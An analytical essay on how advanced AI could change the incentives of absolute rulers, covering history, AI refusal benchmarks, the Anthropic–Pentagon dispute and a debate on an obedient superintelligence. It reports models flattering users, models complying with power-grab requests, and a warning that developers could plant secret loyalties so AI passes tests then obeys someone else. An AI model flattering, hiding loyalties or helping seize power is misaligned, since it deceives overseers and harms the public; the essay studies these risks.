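Gulf rulers may also give money away because they are afraid. In early 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world, Saudi Arabia announced roughly $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and other benefits. Qatar had no serious protests that year but still raised the pay of citizens in government jobs by 60%. The raise could have been a precaution, or the ruling family may have been glad to share with people it regarded as its own.

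A better test of whether rulers are generous without a selfish reason is how they treat people who can't threaten them. Migrant workers get far less than citizens, although even $2,000 a year would be a large sum to many of them. Foreign aid looks slightly more generous. In 2013 the United Arab Emirates gave away more than 1% of its national income, a larger share than any other donor reporting to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. But much of that money went to Egypt, whose army had just overthrown a government the Emirates disliked.

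Rulers can also change who counts as a citizen. Kuwait's emir suspended parliament in May 2024, and over the following year his government revoked the citizenship of tens of thousands of people. Many were women who had given up their previous nationality to become Kuwaiti through marriage.

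## What AI would change in a ruler's situation

Leopold could ignore what the Congolese wanted, and Gulf monarchs do not need most of their citizens' labour. But all of these rulers needed guards and officials, had foreign rivals and grew old. Advanced AI could change each of these things, probably at different times. The last column of the table gives a judgement, based on past rulers, of how people would fare if only that feature changed.

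| Feature of past rule | What AI could change | How far this had gone by late 2026 | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need for supporters | Obedient machines replace soldiers and officials | Armies use AI for analysis and planning, but still depend on people | Worse |
| Need for labour and taxes | Machines produce what the ruler wants | AI does much office work but little physical work | Worse for people who can strike or vote |
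| Fear of overthrow | Surveillance and loyal machines stop revolts early | Surveillance is widespread, but no ruler is safe because of AI | Unclear |
| Poor information | Advisers have no reason to fear the ruler | Models often flatter their users | Fewer blunders, but more danger for dissidents |
| Scarcity | Generosity costs the ruler less | Hardly begun | Probably better |
| Rival states | One country could dominate the rest | The United States and China both have capable AI | Unclear |
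| Death | Rulers live much longer, or AI enforces their wishes after they die | Not begun | Probably worse |

### A general who refused

On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law. Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun, the head of the army's special forces, sent troops to parliament on the defence minister's orders. According to Bloomberg's *Special Forces Chief in Seoul Defied Order to Drag Out Lawmakers* (2024), he said three days later that he had defied a further order to remove the lawmakers by force. NPR's *After trying to impose martial law, South Korea's president faces an impeachment* (2024) quotes him as saying that he didn't pass the order on because he thought it was clearly illegal and that soldiers who carried it out would face legal consequences, although he knew that refusing was insubordination.

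The soldiers also hesitated when citizens blocked their way. The Boston Globe's *How S. Korea democracy prevailed over reckless leader* reports that this gave lawmakers time to gather and vote to lift martial law. Just Security puts the vote within two and a half hours of Yoon's declaration. The Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025, and a criminal court convicted him in February 2026. JURIST's *Impeached South Korea president denies ordering arrest of lawmakers* (2025) reports that Yoon denied ordering the military to drag anyone out.

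Kwak obeyed his first order and refused only the second, so his refusal was far from certain. One of his reasons was that courts might later punish people who obeyed. Small Wars Journal also links the soldiers' restraint to the lessons of the 1980 Gwangju uprising, when South Korean troops killed many protesters. A robot wouldn't fear prison or feel ashamed of Gwangju, so it would refuse only if somebody had designed or trained it to.

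### Would AI systems refuse?

Some AI systems already refuse to help people take power, but not reliably. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 American and Chinese language models. On average, the models refused 23.6% of requests in which a user wanted to gain power by taking it from someone else. They refused 13.8% when one person would lose power and 41.3% when a whole society would.

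Many of the requests were about workplaces, markets or fiction, and none specified a method, so models might refuse an order to arrest a parliament much more often. But across all the requests about shifting power, one model refused only 1.0% and another 35.1%, so a ruler could choose the most compliant model, though he would more likely have his own trained to obey him. The models had about twice the odds of refusing a power grab when the user was an AI agent, which might matter in an automated government where one AI system passed orders to another.

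Refusals by AI models can also help whoever makes the rules. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison and Manuali (2026) asked models to help people get around rules that were unjust or absurd, came from an illegitimate authority, or had justified exceptions. The models refused 75.4% of the time, often after discussing why the rule might not deserve obedience. If a dictator made it a crime to leave the country without a permit, models like these might refuse to help people escape.

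Even if AI systems refused as often as soldiers do, they would restrain a ruler less. If an order must pass through ten commanders, and each independently has an 80% chance of obeying, there is an 11% chance that all ten obey. Ten copies of one AI model would usually all obey or all refuse. The ruler could find out which by testing the model in private, whereas testing ten generals this way would probably start rumours of a coup. If the model refused, he could have it retrained.

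### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute in 2026 showed how a government may react when a company tries to limit what its AI does. Contracts with Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the Pentagon told the company to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not these two.

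In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive argued that the law had not kept up with surveillance. The government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He also thought that current AI was too unreliable for autonomous weapons and couldn't be trusted to show the judgement that professional troops do, though he did not oppose such weapons in principle.

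The next day, 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk and accused it of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Both men argued that such decisions belong to the elected commander-in-chief, not to a company. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei agreed that operational decisions belong to the military and said his two exceptions concerned only broad areas of use.

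In August 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*). The judge also found that the limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically, see what the Pentagon asked Claude, or alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon was using it.

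In September, another court sided with the Pentagon in a case about a different law. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude not to perform some national-security functions. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that in October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought in November that the full court would probably agree to do so.

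The Pentagon had understandable reasons for its position. A weapon that refuses a lawful order can get soldiers killed, and a company that could veto military operations would hold a lot of unaccountable power. Neither side was arguing about a coup, but the dispute suggests that contracts would not restrain a ruler willing to break them, because the company may not know he has done so. A system trained to refuse might restrain him, but armies have strong reasons not to buy one. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers.

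### Labour and taxes

By late 2026, AI could do much of the work of programmers and office staff, but people still did most physical work. Governments also still needed people's taxes. In rich countries, personal income taxes and social security contributions bring in about half of all tax revenue.

Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and that this could eventually fall below $1, though robots would need to improve greatly to match people at every task. Even at $1 an hour, robots might not end forced labour. Suppose a captive eats $3 worth of food a day and works ten hours, doing work that would cost $10 with robots. The ruler gains up to $7 a day, minus the cost of guarding him. Ignoring the cost of guarding him, forced labour would stay profitable until robots cost less than 30 cents an hour. Below that price, a ruler who cared only about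 money would have no reason to keep the captive alive.

The histories of the Congo and the Gulf suggest that a ruler's need for people's work protects them mainly if they can withhold it. People who can strike, emigrate or vote out a government therefore have the most to lose from automation. Forced labourers have less to lose, and might even gain if the ruler left them alone.

### Surveillance and the fear of overthrow

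East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff and a large network of informants in 1989 to watch 16 million people. AI could read everyone's messages with far fewer staff. But surveillance keeps a ruler in power only if people or machines will act on what it finds. The Stasi knew that people were unhappy, yet the security forces let about 70,000 people march through Leipzig on 9 October 1989, and the regime fell.

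The economist Martin Beraja and three colleagues reported in 2023 that local governments in China bought more facial recognition technology after unrest during the 2010s. The purchases also seem to have helped prevent protests. Good weather usually makes protests more likely, but it had less effect in places that had bought more of the technology. This is better evidence than a simple comparison of protests, because the weather doesn't depend on what the police buy.

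Effective surveillance may also make a ruler less generous. Xu Xu found in 2021 that an earlier Chinese surveillance programme led local governments to arrest more activists and provide fewer public goods. One explanation is that a government that can identify the few people who might organize a revolt has less need to keep everyone else content, so even people who never protest end up worse off.

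Such systems have limits. In November 2022, people in many Chinese cities protested against strict Covid rules despite the cameras, and the government dropped most of the rules within weeks. Police used phone data to trace people who had been near the protests. Language models could make this kind of tracing easier. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned a user who had asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for tracking the travel of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. The user was apparently linked to the Chinese government. It is unclear whether anyone built the system.

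A ruler who depends on AI for his safety may also have to fear the people who develop it, as well as the AI itself, which might have goals of its own. Forethought warns that developers could give AI systems secret loyalties, so that an army of robots could pass every test and then obey somebody else. One hidden change could spread to every later system, because AI would help to build its successors. A single disloyal engineer might bring down a dictator who relies on one AI system, whereas a dictator with a thousand generals can survive a disloyal one. The dictator might therefore treat engineers much as earlier dictators treated generals, and keep worrying after he had removed them, since he couldn't be sure what they had left in the system.

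### Candid advisers

Frightened officials tell dictators what they want to hear. An AI adviser has no family to protect or career to lose, so it could be more honest. In Egorov and Sonin's model, rulers also worry that a capable adviser will betray them. A ruler who trusted his AI could have competent advice without that worry.

So far, though, AI models have been prone to flattery because people like it. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2023 that five AI assistants often told users what they seemed to want to hear. In the data used for training, people tended to prefer answers that matched their own views, so training on those preferences can reward flattery. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT days after releasing it because the update praised users too readily. The company said it had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback.

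Myra Cheng and colleagues reported later that year that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In their experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to make up. They also trusted that model more and were more willing to use it again. These studies tested older models, and newer ones may flatter less, but a ruler who wanted a flattering adviser could have one made.

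Whether a ruler would want an honest AI adviser probably depends on the subject. A ruler planning an invasion has a strong reason to ask for an honest forecast, and better forecasts might prevent some wars. He has less reason to welcome criticism of his favourite policy. Mao dismissed Peng Dehuai for his accurate criticism of the Great Leap Forward.

AI also can't report opinions that people hide. Eddie Yang's working paper *The Digital Dictator's Dilemma* argues that repression makes people censor themselves, which leaves AI systems with less useful data about dissent. Yang found that this made AI worse at recognizing material to censor, especially in a crisis, when people suddenly speak openly. A ruler might get around this by watching what people buy or whom they meet. But a ruler's ignorance sometimes protects people, since he can't arrest critics he doesn't know about.

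### Scarcity and rival states

Stalin and Mao exported grain during famines because they thought foreign machinery mattered more than the peasants. If AI and robots made machinery and food very cheap, a ruler would not have to choose between them, and famines like these should become much less likely. Being generous would also cost rulers less, as it does in Qatar. But Obiang's record shows that rulers may not share even when they easily could. Land would also remain scarce, and a ruler might want people's land for power plants or data centres.

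Foreign rivals have both caused and ended atrocities. Fear of foreign attack was one reason for Stalin's rush to industrialize. But foreign campaigners helped to end Leopold's rule in the Congo, and foreign armies removed Idi Amin and the Khmer Rouge in 1979. Forethought thinks that very fast AI progress could let one country dominate all the others. That might end wars between states, but a bad ruler's victims would have nobody to rescue them and nowhere to flee.

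No country was close to that position in late 2026. Martorell and colleagues tested 12 American and 12 Chinese models with similar average scores on two tests of ability, although they didn't choose only each country's strongest models.

### Death and succession

On 3 September 2025, a microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin, both 72, talking about longevity as they walked to a military parade in Beijing. Troianovski and Buckley's *In a hot mic moment, Xi and Putin muse about organ transplants* reports that Xi suggested people might soon live to 150. The Moscow Times' *Putin and Xi Caught on Hot Mic Discussing Longevity and ‘Immortality’* (2025) reports that Putin's interpreter said repeated organ transplants would let people "live younger and younger" and even become immortal.

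This was small talk, so it is weak evidence that either man plans to rule for another 78 years. Semafor's *Putin, Xi discuss immortality in hot-mic moment* (2025) points out that ageing affects the whole body, so repeatedly replacing one organ is unlikely to help. AI might speed up research into ageing, but no treatment available in 2026 comes close to what they described.

Ending death from old age would prevent wars of succession, which killed many people in medieval Europe. It would also remove one of the few reliable ways people have escaped bad rulers. Suppose one ruler in five is terrible. If each rules for twenty years, a country has a 67% chance of getting at least one terrible ruler in a century, but each one is gone after twenty years. If one man rules for the whole century, the chance is 20%, but if he is terrible, people suffer for all hundred years. The average number of terrible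 years per century is twenty in both cases.

Succession has often produced better rulers than a random draw would, because people learn from the previous ruler. The men who took over after Stalin died in 1953 soon released many prisoners and gave up mass terror, partly because they had feared for their own lives. China's economic reforms also could not begin until Mao died.

AI might let a ruler keep control after he dies. Forethought suggests that coup leaders could use AI systems to pursue their goals far into the future. Francisco Franco tried something similar with a human successor. In 1969 he chose Prince Juan Carlos and told Spaniards that everything was securely tied up, but after Franco died in 1975, the new king helped to dismantle the dictatorship. An AI system trained to carry out Franco's wishes might have continued to do so indefinitely.

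### Transition and settled rule

History should be most useful for the transition, while the ruler still has rivals and depends partly on people. If officers have a 20% chance of a successful coup today but expect only 2% once robots replace their troops, Sudduth's model implies that they have a strong reason to act at once. The ruler knows this, so he may purge them early or hide what the robots are for. His allies may also realize that he will soon no longer need them. Van der Maat's research suggests that such rivalry can lead to mass killing, and Valentino found that mass killing often followed a change of leader.

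The danger also depends on whether AI replaces soldiers or workers first. If it replaces soldiers first, the ruler's position will be closer to Leopold's in the Congo. If it replaces workers first, he will be more like a ruler with oil. That seems less likely to end in mass forced labour, but he would still fear a revolt.

Settled rule would begin once the ruler had no serious rivals and AI did everything he needed. Most of the research on coups, purges and civil wars would then be of little use for predicting his behaviour, because it covers rulers with enemies. His behaviour during the transition wouldn't be a reliable guide either, since Augustus became milder after beating his rivals and Stalin became worse.

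## Whether a fully secure ruler would become better or worse

In 2026, the AI safety researcher Seth Herd and a writer who uses the name cousin_it debated how a ruler would behave if he were completely secure and needed nobody. They imagined one person commanding an obedient superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Herd thinks this person would probably treat people well and become better over time, while cousin_it expects most people to fare badly. They revised their statements in response to each other for about a month and still disagreed.

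Herd is probably right that a secure ruler would have fewer reasons to hurt people. There is much less evidence that security would make him kinder, and even a small chance of a sadistic ruler could outweigh a large chance of a decent one.

### Herd's argument

Herd makes his case in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (ASI is short for artificial superintelligence). His argument has five premises:

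1. Past rulers did most of their harm because they were afraid, wanted more wealth or didn't know what was going on.
2. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence would be safe, could have almost anything he wanted and could get an honest answer to any question.
3. Nearly everyone, including most powerful people, wishes others more good than ill.
4. Generosity would cost this ruler almost nothing, so even weak goodwill would make his subjects rich.
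5. People grow when they feel safe and hear honest criticism, and he might have centuries in which to do so.

Herd concludes that secure power "probably purifies". He means that the ruler would gradually make his beliefs and values more consistent, which would improve a mostly good person but make a sadist worse. He gives a 90–99% chance of good or very good outcomes and a 1–10% chance of very bad ones, but says he is very unsure.

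One of his examples is Russian serfdom. He argues that nobles mostly mistreated serfs for money, often when facing ruin themselves, and that sadism was rare. But he says that everything he knows about the period comes from asking AI models. It is hard to know how rare sadism was, because serfs had few safe ways to report it. In 1767 Catherine the Great banned them from petitioning her against their masters. The next year the noblewoman Darya Saltykova received a life sentence for killing 38 people, mostly serfs, after officials had ignored complaints about her for years. She was rich, and each death left her with one less worker, so neither fear nor greed explains what she did.

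### cousin_it's argument

cousin_it starts from history, in which people have usually fared worse when their ruler's power was more absolute. Leopold II, for example, treated Belgians far better than the Congolese. A ruler who needed nobody's labour might treat people as the United States treated Native Americans. Even if he had land and resources to spare, he might prefer to spend them on new creatures of his own design, or keep the people he liked and discard the rest.

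He might also mean well and still do harm. cousin_it imagines a ruler who forces gay people into conversion therapy or tries to create a "New Soviet Man". A wise AI adviser might talk him out of it, but rulers have always liked yes-men, so he would choose an AI that agrees with him. He might then lose touch with reality and come to think of other people as less important, or even less real.

cousin_it goes too far in claiming that abuse depends mostly on the gap in power. Neither Qataris nor Equatorial Guineans can vote out their rulers, yet Qatar's citizens live far better. Another of cousin_it's examples is India, which suffered terrible famines under British rule but none on that scale after independence. This supports the view that people do better when they have some hold over their government. But China also had a government of its own people when tens of millions of them starved in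 the Great Leap Forward. The difference between the two countries probably had more to do with India's elections and free press than with independence itself.

Both writers would prefer that nobody build an obedient superintelligence, but they disagree about whether giving powerful AI to many people would be safer than giving it to one ruler. Herd fears that somebody would use it to invent a devastating weapon. One could therefore share cousin_it's low opinion of rulers and still agree with Herd that a single ruler would be less dangerous.

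### Fear and ignorance as causes of harm

The best experimental support for Herd comes from Maner and Mead, who found that dominant leaders sabotaged their own groups only when they might lose their position. However, those leaders had little to gain from sabotage when their position was safe. In Bendahan's experiments, leaders who had nothing to fear could make money by harming their followers, and most of the leaders with the greatest power did.

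The purges that Sudduth studied are weak evidence against Herd's argument, because those dictators still feared later coups. Stalin's terror is a bigger problem for it, since he may have been afraid even without a strong rival. A ruler like him might not believe an AI that told him he was safe.

A ruler may fear disapproval as well as a coup. One commenter on the debate pointed out that many people in no physical danger still worry about what others think of them, so a ruler might try to control people's opinions. Herd replied that this worry is much milder than the fear of being tortured to death, and that the easiest way to win approval is to improve people's lives. He added that the ruler could instead have his AI make everyone admire him, and that this need not be very harmful in itself. That claim is hard to reconcile with his essay, which calls directly controlling people's thoughts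 obviously evil.

To show how ignorance can cause harm, Herd cites the "Ryazan miracle" of 1959, when a regional party chief promised Khrushchev that he would triple meat production in a year. He met the target by slaughtering so many animals that production later collapsed, and then he apparently killed himself. An honest AI might well have prevented that. Herd also suggests that famines caused by bad management have killed at least ten times as many people as malice has, but that ratio is too high for the worst rulers. The Soviet famine of 1932–1933 killed about two to three times as many people as Stalin's executions, camps and deportations did, and most of Hitler's victims died because he wanted them dead. An honest AI also wouldn't do much good if the ruler knew about the harm and carried on, as Mao did during the Great Leap Forward.

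### How much a very rich ruler would share

A ruler who had everything he wanted would have no reason to steal, but one commenter in a discussion of Davidson's Forethought essay argued that people never reach that point. People in rich countries have far more than they need to survive, yet most still want more and share little with strangers.

How much this matters depends on what the ruler wants. Suppose his satisfaction is ln(x) + 0.01 ln(y), where x is what he spends on himself and y is what he spends on his subjects. Each extra palace pleases him less than the last, and he is most satisfied when he spends about 1% of his income on his subjects, however rich he gets. If he becomes a thousand times richer, they receive a thousand times as much.

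Now suppose he wants to put his statue on as many planets as possible, and each statue pleases him as much as the last. If he spends x on statues and gives y to his subjects, and his satisfaction is x + 100 ln(y), he gives away 100 whether his income is 10,000 or 10 million. He can become a thousand times richer without his subjects gaining anything, and he may also want their land for statues.

The contrast between the Gulf monarchs and Obiang suggests that real rulers include both kinds. So rulers are more likely to treat people well when they give up little by doing so, but Herd is too confident that a little goodwill would be enough.

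### More goodwill than ill will

One reader of *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* called its argument wishful thinking. He objected that evil usually consists of harming people for a small profit or a little pleasure, so having something to gain does not excuse past rulers. Herd replied that profit would no longer matter to a ruler whose AI could produce anything, and that a ruler needs only slightly more empathy than sadism to create a good future on average.

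The reader is right about how to judge those rulers, but Herd's reply matters for predicting what they would do. Suppose a landowner could give up one coin to spare a serf suffering as bad as losing ten. If he refuses, he cares less than a tenth as much about the serf as about himself. He may care a hundredth as much, not at all, or want the serf to suffer. Men with these three attitudes would behave alike while kindness was expensive, but differently once it was free. Their record therefore doesn't show which of them would be preferable as an absolute ruler.

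A more serious problem is that people don't feel the same way about everyone. Herd gave an early version of his argument in the comments on *Alignment to Evil*, and another commenter replied that people can feel great empathy for those inside their moral circle and sadism towards those outside it. A ruler could have far more goodwill than ill will overall and still wish ill on 5% of the world's eight billion people, which is 400 million.

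Herd hoped that conversations with the AI would expand the ruler's moral circle over many lifetimes. Another commenter thought it might shrink as he grew callous from treating people like dolls. A ruler might also alter his own mind so much that human psychology no longer predicted his behaviour. There is no evidence about anyone who has lived that long or changed that much.

### Would the ruler think about his values?

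Herd expects the best outcomes from a ruler who thinks carefully about his values over decades or centuries. A commenter on the debate objected that comfort would make such a ruler complacent, because moral progress often comes from hard work and unpleasant feelings, which he could avoid. The commenter compared the ruler to a three-year-old who gets whatever he asks for and never faces a challenge unless he requests one.

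The same commenter pointed out that a ruler might ask an AI for many things besides help with becoming a better person. He might first ask it to alter his mind in a way that ended his interest in moral questions. Suppose that each year he has a 2% chance of starting serious moral reflection and an 8% chance of making a change that rules it out for good. Over a very long reign, one of these is almost certain to happen, but the chance that reflection comes first is only 2/(2 + 8), or 20%. If the chance of such a change were 1% a year, reflection would come first 67% of the time.

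Herd answered that he doesn't expect anyone's values to change. In his view, the ruler only has to tell his AI to make life better for people, and the average person's existing values would lead him to do that. This is easier to believe than his original argument, but it abandons much of that argument. He argued in the essay that the long-term outcome probably won't depend on the values a ruler starts with. If a good outcome comes from the values the ruler already has, those values matter a great deal, and so does who takes power.

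In Herd's account, the ruler will hear people call him a tyrant and a buffoon, and will almost certainly ask his AI whether they have a point. If he wants flattery, he will have to request it, and he will remember doing so. But Herd concedes in a footnote that leaders tend to collect sycophants and may order their AI to flatter them. A ruler could also avoid criticism without asking for flattery. If he only asks his AI to design palaces, it can be honest without telling him anything about how he treats people.

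*AI centralization and the One Ring* suggests that great power makes people worse by insulating them from social pressure. People behave well partly because they depend on others with about as much power, and an absolute ruler wouldn't depend on anyone that powerful. The experiments in which power made people more helpful when watched, but perhaps less helpful when unwatched, weakly support this.

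Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* also raises the concern that a lone ruler would be surrounded by people who depended on him and wouldn't argue with him forcefully. It predicts that most of the improvement in powerful people's moral thinking would come from having ten to a hundred of them instead of one, provided they disagree and talk to each other. It estimates that between 1 in 10 and 1 in 10,000 people would be "superreflectors", who would have AI build the best case for every known system of human values and invent millions of new ones. A ruler chosen at random would therefore have at most a 10% chance of being one. These are guesses, and a ruler could improve a lot without reflecting nearly that much.

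Herd expects that most people who thought for long enough would reach roughly the same view: others should be free and happy, while they themselves keep plenty for their own projects. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* argues that there is more hope in compromise. If a mostly great future is hard to achieve, the paper argues, the most likely way to get there is for people whose values partly agree to trade with one another. Nobody would have enough power to bargain with a single ruler. The paper also reports that one of its authors, the philosopher Will MacAskill, expects the future to achieve only 5–10% of its potential value even if humanity survives. His estimate isn't specifically about dictators, but it makes near-ideal outcomes under one seem less likely.

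### Cruelty, neglect and imposed ideals

A secure ruler could harm people because he wanted them to suffer, because he didn't care about them, or because he wanted them to live by his ideals. The changes Herd describes would affect each motive differently.

| Kind of harm | Would security reduce it? | Would abundance reduce it? | Would an honest adviser reduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruelty | Only if he was cruel out of fear | No, it would make cruelty cheaper | Probably not |
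| Neglect | No | Yes, unless he wanted people's land | Yes, if he cared a little and asked |
| Imposed ideals | No, he could start without fear of revolt | No, it would give him more means | Only if his ideals depended on mistakes about facts |

Herd's argument is strongest where the danger is neglect, since even slight concern could be enough if helping people cost nothing. It is harder to assess cousin_it's fear that the ruler would lose interest in humans altogether. In the comments on Davidson's essay for Forethought, one person expected AI companions to be funnier, kinder and more attractive than people. Another replied that people want love, admiration or even fear from other humans, and that machines wouldn't satisfy them. But a ruler who wanted human company would need only a few thousand people, so this desire wouldn't do much to protect the billions of others.

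Imposed ideals may be the most likely of the three harms, because a ruler could impose them with good intentions, as many officials did in the boarding schools for Native American children. Herd would call a future fairly good if it were permanently committed to some set of traditional values and everyone in it was happy. Those happy people could include a gay man whom the ruler had "cured" and who now said he was glad. *AI centralization and the One Ring* compares living under an all-powerful but kind organization to being a slave with a kind master, which is bad even if the master never mistreats anyone. So part of the disagreement is about which futures count as good, and a 90–99% chance of a good future is less reassuring to someone who thinks freedom matters in itself.

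Fanatics could both impose their ideals and be cruel. A comment on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that they are more dangerous than "pure conquerors", who have no reason to want anyone to suffer forever and might be open to changing their minds. In a survey from the same piece, some people wanted to create a hell. Some of them may have been joking, but probably not most, because a joker would have had to answer several questions consistently. A commenter on *Alignment to Evil* suspects that many were joking, because the share was about the same in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, but it was higher in the other three countries.

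### If 2% or 10% of likely rulers are sadistic

A commenter on *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* guesses that about 1% of people are more sadistic than empathetic when under no pressure. If these people were twice as likely as others to gain absolute power, about 2% of absolute rulers would be sadistic. If they were eleven times as likely, the share would be 10%.

Nobody knows how strong this selection is. Davidson expects dark traits to be common among people who seize power, and he writes in his essay for Forethought that people vary enormously in how moral they are and that the selection could be very strong. He suggests that abundance might make such people behave better, but this applies less to sadists, who enjoy hurting others for its own sake. *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* argues that people become rulers mostly because they are competent, and its author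 guesses in the comments that Putin is worse than about 90% of people. If that is typical of rulers, selection for bad character exists but is fairly mild.

Suppose that sadistic rulers always create a terrible future and other rulers never do. The chance of a terrible future then equals the chance that the ruler is sadistic. Whether that is 2% or 10%, it is within Herd's range. But fanatics who aren't sadists could also create a terrible future. If 5% of the other rulers did so, the total would be about 7% or 14.5%. So if one likely ruler in ten is sadistic, Herd's estimate holds only if no other ruler would create a terrible future.

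These chances don't show whether the gamble is worth taking, because a terrible future might be much worse than a good one is good. The table counts a good future as +1 and again assumes that only sadists create terrible ones.

| Share of likely rulers who are sadistic | Average if a terrible future counts as −1 | Average if it counts as −10 | Average if it counts as −100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | +0.96 | +0.78 | −1.02 |
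| 10% | +0.80 | −0.10 | −9.10 |

If 2% of rulers are sadists, the average outcome is positive unless a terrible future is more than 49 times as bad as a good one is good. If 10% are, the threshold falls to nine times. So the choice between 2% and 10% can decide whether absolute rule looks good or bad on average, even though a good outcome is very likely either way.

The harm a sadistic ruler would do depends on how many people he wants to hurt. *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* argues that a man who hates Bob might torture Bob forever, but would hardly ever create trillions of copies of Bob to torture. If most sadists tormented a few thousand enemies and left everyone else alone, the result would be horrible but might not outweigh billions of good lives. A commenter replied that some people might torture people for fun, like those who post flashing images on epilepsy forums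 to trigger seizures.

Herd thinks a small group that shared control would be safer than one ruler. If 10% of likely rulers are sadistic and three randomly chosen people decide by majority vote, the chance of a sadistic majority is 2.8%. But people who seize power together aren't chosen at random. *The value of moral diversity* predicts that they would be a close-knit group from similar backgrounds. A sadist might well pick other sadists as partners, or people too frightened to vote against him.
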